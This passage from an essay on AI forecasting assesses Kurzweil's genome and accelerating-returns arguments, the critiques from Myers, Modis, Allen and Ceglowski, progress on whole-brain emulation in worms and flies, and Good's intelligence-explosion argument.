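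Press reports disagreed about when Kurzweil expected the brain to be reverse-engineered. Ganapati's article, as Gizmodo republished it, said it might be only a decade away. Another version, Wired's *Reverse engineering of human brain* (2010), gave two decades and the year 2030. Kurzweil said he had meant two decades, and that by then people would understand the brain's basic principles of operation. Even the Gizmodo version quotes him as saying that the aim was not necessarily "a grand simulation", and that a perfect simulation would do nothing until someone trained it.

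### Myers's objection and Kurzweil's reply

PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, read the Gizmodo version and replied rudely, but he also raised a serious objection. *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* argues that the genome does not contain the brain's design. It contains molecular tools, with regulatory switches that make cells respond to their surroundings. A brain forms as billions of cells interact, and a gene's effect depends on which other proteins are present and what the neighbouring cells are doing. Myers wrote that the genome is "not the program; it's the data", and he considered the organism's development to be the program.

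One of Myers's examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids. He estimated that Kurzweil's arithmetic allowed about 12 bytes of code for it. RHEB helps control cell growth through a pathway that involves several other proteins. Biologists learned this by altering one protein and measuring the others, and could not have worked it out from the sequence. Myers correctly predicted that in 2020 nobody would be able to give a computer an unknown protein sequence and get back a complete description of its functions. By then DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of many proteins, which Myers had called an essential first step, but a protein's shape does not fully describe what it does in a cell.

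Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain's design from DNA. He had used the genome to put a limit on the design's complexity, in response to people who believed that a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. His earlier talk supports this account. In it, he expected to learn how the brain works from brain scans and models of its regions, and he used the genome only to estimate the size of the task.

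Myers rejected the limit too. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, he argued that if a process starts with some initial information and later interactions add more, the amount of initial information puts no upper bound on the complexity of the result. Counting the transistors in an Intel chip, for example, would not show how much information it takes to make all the operating systems and games that run on it, and a perfect emulator of the chip would not include a game such as *Halo*. He also denied that repeated modules make the brain simple. Pyramidal neurons, a common type in the cortex, share a general form, but each one is different, and the genome does not specify the differences.

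This argument works only where information comes in from outside. If a process follows fixed rules and receives no input, its rules and starting state completely describe whatever it produces. Interactions between cells can make the outcome extremely hard to predict without making its shortest description any longer. Chance does add information, but a designer could use different random numbers and still get a working brain. Programmers wrote the games on Myers's chip, so those did come from outside. Their counterpart in a person is what the person learns, which Kurzweil deliberately left out.

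Kurzweil's limit has a different weakness, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The genome's instructions work only because a living cell and the laws of chemistry carry them out. Running them on a computer would also require code for the cell and the chemistry, which Kurzweil's million lines do not include. This code might be short, since physical laws can often be stated briefly, but a program that tracked every molecule would be hopelessly slow. A faster one would need shortcuts that nobody has worked out.

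In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), the neurologist Steven Novella sided more with Myers than with Kurzweil. Kurzweil had written of the brain "prior to" its interaction with the environment, and Novella objected that no such brain exists. The visual cortex organises itself in response to light, vision with two eyes requires the use of both, and the language areas need exposure to language. He also thought Kurzweil had dismissed the wiring too quickly, because each copy of a module connects to the rest of the brain in its own way.

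Novella gave Kurzweil credit for seeing that some technologies improve exponentially. The human genome project, for example, looked hopelessly slow at first but finished early. But Novella objected that the last tenth of the genome was no harder to read than the first, while the brain looks more complicated the more researchers learn about it. Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen also made this objection.

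He is right about the environment, but this weakens Kurzweil's argument less than it seems to. A child's brain develops normally with ordinary light, movement and speech, which the builders of a machine could supply. They would have to add this input to Kurzweil's recipe, but they would not have to write it themselves.

### What neural networks add to the dispute

Neural networks allow a partial test of Kurzweil's argument, because people have the complete program that produces them. A few hundred lines of code can define and train a language model, not counting the software libraries they call. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which take up 350 billion bytes at two bytes each. Kurzweil was therefore right that a short set of instructions can produce a very large and capable system, but as Myers and Novella argued, the instructions are not enough by themselves. The code also needs its libraries,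 much as a gene needs a cell, and hundreds of billions of words of training text.

Neuroscientists have since studied the genome's small size. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) calls the mismatch between the brain's wiring and the genome the "genomic bottleneck" and puts it at six orders of magnitude or more. It attributes the mismatch to the genome encoding general rules for wiring a brain. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) describes the genome as a compressed code that development decodes with the help of the environment. This description is compatible with both Kurzweil's point about compression and Myers's point about development.

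Some researchers have imitated the genome with a small network that generates the connection strengths of a larger one. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), networks made this way performed as well on two simple tasks as networks trained directly, and their connections were far more compressible. These results make Kurzweil's general idea more plausible, but the tasks were far simpler than what a brain does.

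None of this shows when people will find the right program. When Kurzweil called the brain's design "a level of complexity we can manage", he treated a program's length as a measure of its difficulty. But there are 2 to the power of 200 million possible programs of 25 million bytes, and almost all of them are useless. Evolution took billions of years to produce the human genome. Researchers took decades to develop the code that trains a language model, though it is only a few hundred lines long.

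Someone who found a short program that grew a brain might understand the result no better than neuroscientists understand brains now. Researchers can inspect every parameter of a language model and still cannot explain in detail how it arrives at most of its answers.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil based his dates on a general claim about progress. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that evolution speeds up because it uses the methods developed at one stage to create the next, and he regarded technology as a continuation of biological evolution. As a technology becomes cheaper and more useful, people also invest more in it, which speeds up its progress further. Each method eventually reaches its limits, and a new one replaces it. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000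 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

Kurzweil's best evidence came from computing, where progress can be measured in a definite unit, calculations per second per dollar, and other people can check the figures. He plotted the speed that $1,000 would buy for 49 machines built during the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, then every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. The growth continued through the changes from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

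*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) includes a chart, "Countdown to Singularity", that plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows how long it took for the next to arrive. Each step on either axis is a factor of ten. Two billion years passed between the origin of life and complex cells, and fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

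Part of this pattern is unavoidable. If something happened 1,000 years ago, the next milestone on the list came less than 1,000 years later, since it too lies in the past, so no point can lie above the chart's diagonal. The points will also stay near the diagonal if the list includes a few events for each tenfold step back in time. A list of 28 milestones that Kurzweil also reproduces has this property. Life began 4 billion years ago and the next milestone came 2.1 billion years ago, so the gap is about half of the first event's age. The gap is again about half between the industrial revolution, dated 223 years before 2000, and modern physics, dated 100 years before 2000.

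### Milestones chosen in hindsight

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, compiled that list and became one of Kurzweil's main critics. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) recalls someone telling him that he should have included Facebook, and wonders whether Thomas Edison would have agreed. People know and remember more about recent events than distant ones, and Modis suggests that this alone could explain why milestones seem to crowd together. If so, they would seem to crowd towards the present no matter when the list was made.

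Kurzweil's chart also follows the ancestry of only one species, humans. At least seven of its milestones are steps in human evolution, such as the first primates, upright walking and the appearance of *Homo sapiens*. A similar chart for beetles would probably have very few milestones in the last ten million years.

Kurzweil expected to be accused of picking convenient events, so he combined fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. He found the same acceleration in all of them. Modis, who had collected the data, had less confidence in it. Only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent. One had arrived without dates, which Modis filled in himself, another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was a biology professor's class assignment from the Internet. Combining lists removes the quirks of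 individual authors but not a bias they share, and all of these authors were looking back from the present.

Modis tried to supply the missing unit. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If all milestones are equally important, the change each one brings is

ΔC = I / Δt,

where I is the common importance and Δt is the time to the next milestone. This assumes most of what he needed to show, because the acceleration now follows from the spacing of the list. By his formula, the cluster that contains DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy brought about 40 million times as much change as the origin of life. It is hard to think of a meaning of "change" that would make this true.

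In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) fitted an equation to Modis's milestones and found that they follow a hyperbola, not the exponential curve that Kurzweil's law describes. The rate of milestones per year is almost exactly 2.054 / (2029 − t), where t is the year, so it becomes infinite in 2029. Kurzweil expected the singularity in 2045 and seems not to have noticed that the curve is hyperbolic.

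Kurzweil made a similar slip in words when he wrote that twenty years of progress at the year-2000 rate would take fourteen years, and the next twenty years' worth only seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, objects that this quickly becomes absurd if taken literally. If the periods keep halving, they add up to 28 years, and progress becomes infinite in 2028. A rate that doubles every decade has no such end date, because the periods shrink more slowly.

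Korotayev reads 2029 as roughly the point where the pace of progress starts to fall, and he does not expect infinite progress. He is impressed that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, working independently and from different sources, compiled a list that gives 2027. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two people who made their lists at about the same time would share the same hindsight.

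Even a perfect fit would not justify extending the line from organisms to computers, because natural selection drove the biological part of the trend and people with money and plans drove the technological part. The feedback Kurzweil describes does occur in computing, since engineers use today's computers to design the next ones, but early mammals did not design the primates that descended from them.

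### Modis's S-curves

Modis's main objection was that growth levels off. In logistic growth, the rate depends on the current size and on how much room is left, as with rabbits in a fenced field. This produces an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first. Modis calculated that the logistic and exponential curves differ by 15 percent once growth reaches 13 percent of its ceiling. A trend that has just visibly begun to fall below an exponential would have only about a sevenfold increase left.

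Kurzweil agreed that each technology levels off, but said that another replaces it and that any final limit lies far beyond the singularity. He also expected machines that improve their own designs to keep up the pace when people no longer could. Modis answered that a series of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Even if he is right, no one can tell from early data where the larger curve's ceiling is. When Modis fitted an S-curve to world population since the time of Christ, he got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, with an uncertainty of up to 75 percent.

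Modis needed something that would limit computing as the fence and the grass limit the rabbits. He suggested that people would stop wanting faster machines, just as they had stopped wanting thinner pocket calculators. But demand for computing power kept rising fast, as the growth of AI training runs shows.

His own forecasts were too low. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow at most eightfold. Nvidia's H100 of 2022, though a different kind of chip, has 80 billion, about 26 times as many as the Intel processor that ended his chart. He also expected Internet use to grow slowly for about a decade, but the number of users worldwide roughly doubled between 2012 and 2022.

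Modis's S-curve and Kurzweil's exponential curve predicted different dates for milestones. Modis calculated that exponential growth implied new ones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and infinite change soon after 2022. His S-curve put the next one in 2033. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis noted that none of the exponential curve's milestones had appeared. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), however, he counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as the next milestone. That was ten years before the S-curve's date and fourteen years after the first of the exponential curve's dates.

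Modis kept the S-curve and fitted it again. His 2012 fit had put the peak rate of change in the mid-1990s. The new fit, in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), puts the peak roughly twenty years later, at about 2015, between the Internet and AI. Modis now describes the method as approximate and expects the next milestone around 2050.

### Kurzweil's predictions in 2026

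The 2005 book makes several predictions with dates specific enough to check. For the hardware, the table uses Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second.

| Prediction | Date | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers can emulate human intelligence | About 2010 | Met for hardware: one reached 10¹⁵ in 2008 |
| Devices the size of a personal computer can do so | About 2020 | Late: a $10,000 chip managed about a tenth of that |
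| Detailed understanding of every brain region | About 2025 | Missed |
| Effective software models of human intelligence | Mid-2020s | Largely met, but without copying the brain |
| Computers pass the Turing test | End of the 2020s | Met in short tests |
| Nanotechnology makes almost any product cheaply | 2020s | No sign of it |

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time in five-minute conversations. Kurzweil meant the test to show intelligence "indistinguishable from that of biological humans", which is a much higher standard, and his prediction has three years left to come true. His date looked extreme in 2005, but the AI Futures Project, in its update of November 2026, expected more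 capable AI even sooner.

Other forecasts were too optimistic or too vague. At a conference in 2003, James Watson predicted that within fifty years a drug would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight, and Kurzweil said it would take five to ten. No such drug exists, and the successful obesity drugs of the 2020s work mainly by making people eat less. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* argues that his clearest successes were often unoriginal and that most of his predictions have loopholes. Novella had pointed out one loophole in 2010, that someone could claim at almost any time to understand the brain's "basic functions".

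Kurzweil's AI forecasts are still impressive, but they give little support to the arguments behind them. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, but researchers instead trained networks on text without finding out how most of the brain works. Computing also got cheaper more slowly than he expected. He projected that its price would halve at least every year, but in the early 2020s it halved about every two and a half years. Over ten years, that makes computing 16 times cheaper instead of a thousand times. AI still advanced quickly because companies spent far more on training and researchers found much better algorithms. The growth in spending fits Kurzweil's claim that success attracts investment, but that claim does not depend on the genome or on a chart of evolutionary milestones.

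## Copying a brain without understanding it

Kurzweil expected researchers to work out the brain's principles and then write software that used them. Others hoped to skip the first step. They reasoned that the brain is a physical object, and that what it does depends on its parts and how they connect. A good enough scan would capture both, and a computer could run the resulting model even if nobody understood how the brain thinks. This is the argument for whole-brain emulation, which means running a model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain does. An emulated scientist would be a human-level AI, and a faster computer would make it think faster.

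Lincoln Cannon argues in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand, so the singularity does not require understanding.

### A chip copied from photographs

The argument works for at least one complicated machine. The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I, and a nearly identical chip ran Atari's games console. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes how enthusiasts copied the 6502. They dissolved the casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and traced how 3,510 transistors were connected. They then wrote a program that could run *Donkey Kong* by tracking the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

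Copying a system without understanding it still requires understanding its parts. The people who copied the chip could have done so without knowing which transistors add numbers, but they had to know what a transistor does. Every transistor on the chip is the same kind of switch, and its inputs fully determine its output.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it only matches a system's outputs, and an emulation, the kind of copy meant here, if it produces them through the same internal causes. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could write in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the person would contain the memory, or report that it had none.

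### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Emulating an animal's brain takes roughly five steps:

1. Record the activity of its neurons while it is alive.
2. Preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph them with an electron microscope.
3. Trace every neuron through the slices with software, and have people correct the errors. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them.
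4. Assign each connection its strength and timing, and each neuron a rule for responding to its inputs.
5. Run the model, preferably in a simulated body, and compare its activity and behaviour with the animal's.

The fourth step is the main obstacle. A connectome is like a circuit diagram without the component values. Electron microscope images show where two neurons meet, but little about which chemicals pass between them, which receptors receive those chemicals, or which channels let charged atoms through the cell's membrane. These details determine whether a pulse excites or quiets the next neuron, how strongly, and for how long.

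Neurons also influence one another without a synapse, by releasing neuropeptides, small proteins that drift to cells some distance away. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in a roundworm's head and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict because of neuropeptides. No simulation of the worm includes them.

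Recordings could in principle supply the missing values. But nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once while distinguishing each one. In the roundworm, researchers have managed about half. Even good recordings may not be enough, because many different sets of values can produce the same activity. To tell them apart, researchers have to switch neurons on and off and see what changes.

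### The roundworm since 1986

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986, after 15 years of work. Their computer's 64 kilobytes of memory proved too little, so they traced the neurons by hand on printed photographs with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions (where current passes directly between cells) and 2,000 connections to muscles.

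The 1986 map combined parts of five worms, including a larva and a male, so it did not show the brain of any one worm. Later comparisons found that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, though worms with different wiring still behave much alike.

OpenWorm, an open collaboration that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole worm, from ion channels to crawling. Researchers had measured the electrical properties of only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project estimated the rest using data from other species. Its virtual worm can crawl but cannot follow a smell or learn. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the neurons send signals to the body but receive none from it.

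A 2024 model, BAAIWorm, did better. It includes 136 of the worm's neurons, connected to a simulated body with 96 muscles, and the body's movements change what the neurons sense. The virtual worm moves in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical. Its builders checked their model neurons against electrical recordings from only five real ones. They used a program to search for synapse strengths that reproduced recorded brain activity. This is a reasonable way to get around the fourth step, but strengths that reproduce one set of recordings may fail when the worm does something else.

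Another group left out the biology and trained neural networks to predict the worm's brain activity from its recent activity. With recordings from 284 worms, the predictions held up for about 20 seconds. The results suggest that predicting nine times as far ahead would take about 30 times as much data, or recordings from some 8,400 worms.

Nobody has emulated the worm in the forty years since its connectome was mapped. This is strong evidence against the idea that emulation requires little more than a connectome, but weaker evidence that emulation is impossible, because the tools for the other steps are recent and few people have worked on the problem. Researchers first controlled worm neurons with light in 2005, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

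### The Human Brain Project

In a 2009 talk, the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that people could build a human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, a ten-year programme led by Markram with an announced budget of more than €1 billion. Its best-known goal was to simulate the human brain.

Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 threatening to boycott the Human Brain Project. They thought it was too narrow and badly run, and many considered it premature to simulate the whole brain. The project replaced its leadership the next year and moved towards brain atlases, databases and computing tools. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. Researchers still use the tools, but the project never produced a working model of a human brain.

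Most of the data needed to copy a human brain has not been collected. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. It contains about 16,000 neurons, and people have fully checked the tracing of 104 of them. Images of an entire human brain at that resolution would fill more than two billion terabytes.

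Mapping is getting much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at $16,500 per neuron for the original worm and about $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping the human brain's 86 billion neurons would still cost almost $9 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Computing power is a smaller problem. Engineers have already used large clusters of chips to run networks approaching the size of the human brain. The neurons in these networks were very simple, though, and nobody could give them the wiring of a real person.

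### The fruit fly and the claim to have uploaded one

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium of laboratories published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model by treating every neuron as the same simple device, which adds up incoming pulses, lets the total leak away, and fires when the total passes a threshold. They used estimates of each neuron's chemical transmitter to decide whether that neuron excites or inhibits others.

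The model leaves out nearly everything the roundworm modellers struggled to measure, yet it correctly predicted which neurons respond to certain tastes and touches, and identified pathways that control feeding and grooming. These results are the best evidence so far that wiring alone contains a good deal of information about what a brain does.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues found a promising way to supply some of the missing values. They built a network with the wiring of the fly's motion-vision system and trained it on a visual task. Its activity then matched recordings from real flies across dozens of experiments. The method depends on knowing what a circuit is for, which is easier to guess for motion vision than for most of the brain.

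In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and eating a banana, next to a flickering image of its brain. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Millions of people saw the claim.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is far more cautious. The team, which included Shiu, joined his brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of the fly's body. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the program then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body, such as one that sets the walking speed and two that steer. Controllers trained beforehand to imitate real flies turn these commands into leg movements. The team chose some of the links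 between brain and body by hand, and described the visual activity in the video as somewhat "decorative".

Many neuroscientists were annoyed, and some accused the company of gross misrepresentation. One replied to Andregg that such a claim needed evidence and "not just cool visuals". The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* makes the most damaging objection, that the body model could already walk and groom, so a short script could have replaced the brain. A script that made the body groom if there was dust, eat if there was sugar, and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video.

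Andregg answered that uploading comes in degrees. But by that definition, according to the essay, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, and so was any other model that used real wiring. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, asked the field to agree on definitions and tests of success. One useful test would be to scramble the connectome and see whether the virtual fly behaves differently.

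Readers of the essay disagreed about how exact a copy must be. One was optimistic because artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete connections or round off their numbers, and a brain, which has to work in noisy conditions, may be at least as robust. Another objected that rounding errors are mostly independent and tend to cancel out, whereas leaving out a signalling chemical, such as a neuropeptide, affects the whole brain in the same direction. This reader compared the effect to that of LSD, which changes a great deal even at a tiny dose. The second reader has the better argument about neuropeptides, but only experiments can show which chemicals matter for which behaviour.

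Copying only the brain may leave out too much of the animal. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* reports on a map of the fly's whole nervous system, published in June 2026. It suggests that local circuits across the body control much of the fly's behaviour. In Eon's fly, the trained controllers replaced such circuits.

### Neuroscience's methods tried on a processor

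If copying a brain requires understanding its parts, more data may eventually provide that understanding, and an understanding of the whole as well. Jonas and Kording tested this idea on the 6502 microprocessor, in the experiment that Carlsmith cited as a reason for caution. They had the chip's complete connectome, could record every transistor, and already knew how the chip worked. They treated three games as the chip's behaviours, simulated ten seconds of each, and analysed the data with methods that neuroscientists use on brains.

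First they disabled the transistors one at a time, much as researchers study the effects of brain damage. Of the 3,510, about 1,560 were necessary for all three games and a similar number for none. Disabling any one of another 186 stopped only one game. Those transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to need, but a neuroscientist might conclude from the result that the chip has *Donkey Kong* transistors.

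They also looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last dot on the screen, much as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to a particular sight. They found some, but none of those they examined was directly related to brightness. Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms like brain waves, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation.

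Other methods did better. A statistical test for whether activity in one region helps predict activity in another found some of the connections but missed others. A method that reduces thousands of signals to a few found the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But none of the methods revealed how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction, which computer science undergraduates learn.

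The experiment is a good reason to doubt that bigger datasets alone will explain the brain. It does not prove that the methods are useless for brains, which were not engineered and may be divided up differently from processors. Jonas and Kording also made the test harder by only observing the chip as games started up, instead of running simple programs designed to isolate one operation. Someone who already suspected that the chip contained adders could have searched for them.

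The result is mildly encouraging for emulation because it suggests that copying can be easier than understanding. The enthusiasts copied the chip perfectly, while the standard methods failed to explain it even with complete data. But Jonas and Kording point out that neurons behave partly at random and are vastly more complex than transistors, so neuroscience lacks the kind of knowledge about parts that made it possible to copy the chip.

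### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves had made a similar point in October 2011, in an essay that disputed Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs suitable software, which people could get by understanding the brain, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three would take too long. Even a good scan, they argued, is of little use for duplicating a brain unless people know how its parts behave, and research on the roundworm has so far supported this.

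Paul Allen and Mark Greaves expected understanding of the brain to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and have to keep extending their theories. Discoveries also come irregularly. Computing power might double on schedule, but Allen and Greaves saw no sign that brain science was speeding up in the same way.

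In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen seemed not to have read his book. His main replies appear in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that excerpts both sides. Allen had objected that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law, and Kurzweil replied by comparing it to thermodynamics, where a gas behaves predictably even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. The comparison is weak because nobody has derived the rate of progress from the behaviour of inventors, whereas physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the motion of its molecules.

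Kurzweil also repeated his genome argument, which sets an upper limit on how much there is to learn about the brain's design but does not show how fast people will learn it.

In his last reply, he denied that he wanted to simulate a brain without understanding it. He wanted to study how its neurons and modules process information, and use those methods to speed up AI. He therefore disagreed with Cannon and agreed with Allen that brain science had a large part to play, which was a bigger concession than he seems to have noticed. He and Allen differed mostly about how long it would take. AI Impacts concluded that Allen had not given enough evidence to settle the question, since nobody had a good measure of progress in brain science or AI.

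In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, the biomedical engineer Gerald Loeb (2015) compared the complexity brake to space exploration. While engineers went from propeller planes to rockets, astronomers discovered that the universe was far larger than anyone had thought, so the goal of exploring it receded faster than the rockets advanced. Similarly, engineers could soon fit as many transistors on a chip as the brain has neurons, but neuroscientists had meanwhile found that a neuron is much more complicated than a transistor.

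Each new discovery about neurons makes a faithful copy of a brain harder to build, but not tasks such as translating a letter or writing a program, which a machine may be able to do in some simpler way.

### Ceglowski's alchemists

In his Idle Words talk, Ceglowski compared the science of mind to seventeenth-century alchemy. He credited the alchemists with doing careful experiments, keeping notebooks, and correctly believing that matter consists of tiny particles that recombine. But they could not weigh gases precisely enough to discover that the products of a reaction weigh as much as the ingredients. They were also misled by mercury, which seemed important because it is the only metal that is liquid at room temperature.

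Ceglowski thinks we are as unable to tell which clues about the mind matter as alchemists were with matter. All intelligent creatures sleep, for example, and children have to play before they can reason well. Either fact might be essential, or it might be a distraction, as mercury was for the alchemists. He also suspects that people are asking the wrong questions. Alchemists given a modern chemistry textbook would have looked up how to make gold and found that it can be done. But the gold is radioactive, and the same physics has far more important uses that they could not have imagined.

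People can make new things without a theory of how they work, though the results often surprise them. The lack of a theory of intelligence is therefore a good reason to distrust detailed predictions about superintelligence, but it gives us little reason to think that nobody can build one yet. In 1669 the alchemist Hennig Brand boiled down urine in the hope of making gold and discovered phosphorus, about a century before chemists had a sound theory of elements. Smiths made steel for thousands of years without knowing what carbon did to iron.

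### Language models and the need for a theory

Allen and Greaves wrote that the necessary software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". Language models are a direct test of this claim. Their developers trained a large neural network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, using gradient descent to adjust its parameters to reduce its errors, without starting from a theory of memory, grammar or reasoning. The resulting systems hold conversations, write software and prove new theorems.

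The claim was therefore wrong about a large share of intellectual work. Allen and Greaves had considered building AI from scratch, but expected the complexity brake to slow that too. Developers avoided the brake because training produces the program for them. They had to learn how to train large networks, a much smaller subject than human cognition.

Brain science did contribute artificial neurons, a crude version of what biologists knew about real ones in the mid-twentieth century. Loeb predicted that dense networks of these "1950s style neurons" would probably make whole professions obsolete, even if nobody improved them. He was closer to right about this than about the singularity, but he did not think such networks would approach human intelligence.

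In 2016 Ceglowski observed that AI was succeeding because researchers were training fairly simple networks on huge amounts of data. He took this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, since a trained network has no obvious place where it could tweak itself to become smarter. He did not conclude that researchers might build very capable machines this way while still understanding little about the mind.

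Allen's defenders can point out that the singularity has not happened, and that reaching it may require understanding that progress so far has not needed. This is possible, but it is a much weaker claim than the original one, and nobody has identified an ability that training cannot produce.

The success of language models does little to support the case for whole-brain emulation. Training also helped to fill in the missing values in the models of the worm and the fly, but the language models learned from hundreds of billions of words, while the worm's modellers had recordings from 284 animals. Researchers can collect more recordings from worms and fish, whose bodies are small and transparent enough to observe active neurons under a microscope, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. They propose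 learning in small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, and then applying those rules to connectomes of larger brains. If that works, people could copy a brain without knowing how it produces thought, though they would first need to understand very well how neurons work.

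## The machine that designs better machines

Developers trained language models to write software without first having a theory of thought. If AI systems become good enough at this work, they could take over building their own successors. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that this would leave human intelligence far behind. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity, which includes designing machines. Thorstad quotes Good's inference that such a machine "could design even better machines" and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* includes his next sentence, in which he called the machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

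The definition guarantees only that the machine is a better designer than any person. Since people designed it, it should be able to design a machine at least as good as itself, and probably a little better. An explosion also requires every successor to design a better machine, without the improvements shrinking too fast or taking too long. Good did not argue for this step in the passage, and most of the later dispute is about it.

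He relied on two comparisons, of the machine to a human inventor and of the process to a nuclear chain reaction. An inventor's intelligence produces the invention, so more intelligence should produce better inventions. In a chain reaction, a uranium nucleus splits and releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. The reaction grows explosively if each split causes more than one further split on average, and dies out if it causes fewer than one. But uranium nuclei are all equally easy to split, while each improvement to an AI may be harder to find than the last.

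### Brain surgery and a desert island

In his Idle Words talk, Ceglowski argued that a rapid intelligence explosion needs some feature of the AI that can be improved over and over, with each improvement making the AI better at improving itself. He objected that minds can't be improved this way. A surgeon cannot find the part of her own brain that is good at neurosurgery and operate on it repeatedly until she is the greatest neurosurgeon in history, because everything in a brain is connected to everything else. Ceglowski thought AI systems might be just as interconnected. He parodied the idea of a rapid explosion with a joke-telling robot that rewrites itself over a weekend while its designers are at home, and by Monday is so funny that they die laughing.

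He was largely right about the inside of a trained network. But AI companies mostly get better models by training new ones, and training depends on separate parts, such as the code, the data, the network's design and the chips. People or AI systems can improve any of these without understanding the tangled network that training produces, so an AI that can't rework its own network directly could still help train a better one.

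Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms using language models, to improve a matrix-multiplication routine that helps train its Gemini models. According to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, the routine improved by 23 percent, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1 percent. An AI system had improved part of the process that produces its successors. The gain was small because the routine took up only about 5 percent of the training time, so speeding it up could never have saved more than that.

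Ceglowski's weekend still looks too short for this kind of improvement, since training a large model usually takes weeks or months. But slow training would only slow the loop, and the brain-surgery objection was supposed to show that the loop could not run at all.

His other objection comes from *Gilligan's Island*, an American television comedy about castaways. The brilliant Professor can make a radio out of coconuts but never manages to build a boat. Ceglowski added that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make chips again. He concluded that intelligence is spread across a whole civilisation and that people who fear superintelligence wrongly treat intelligence as a property of single minds.

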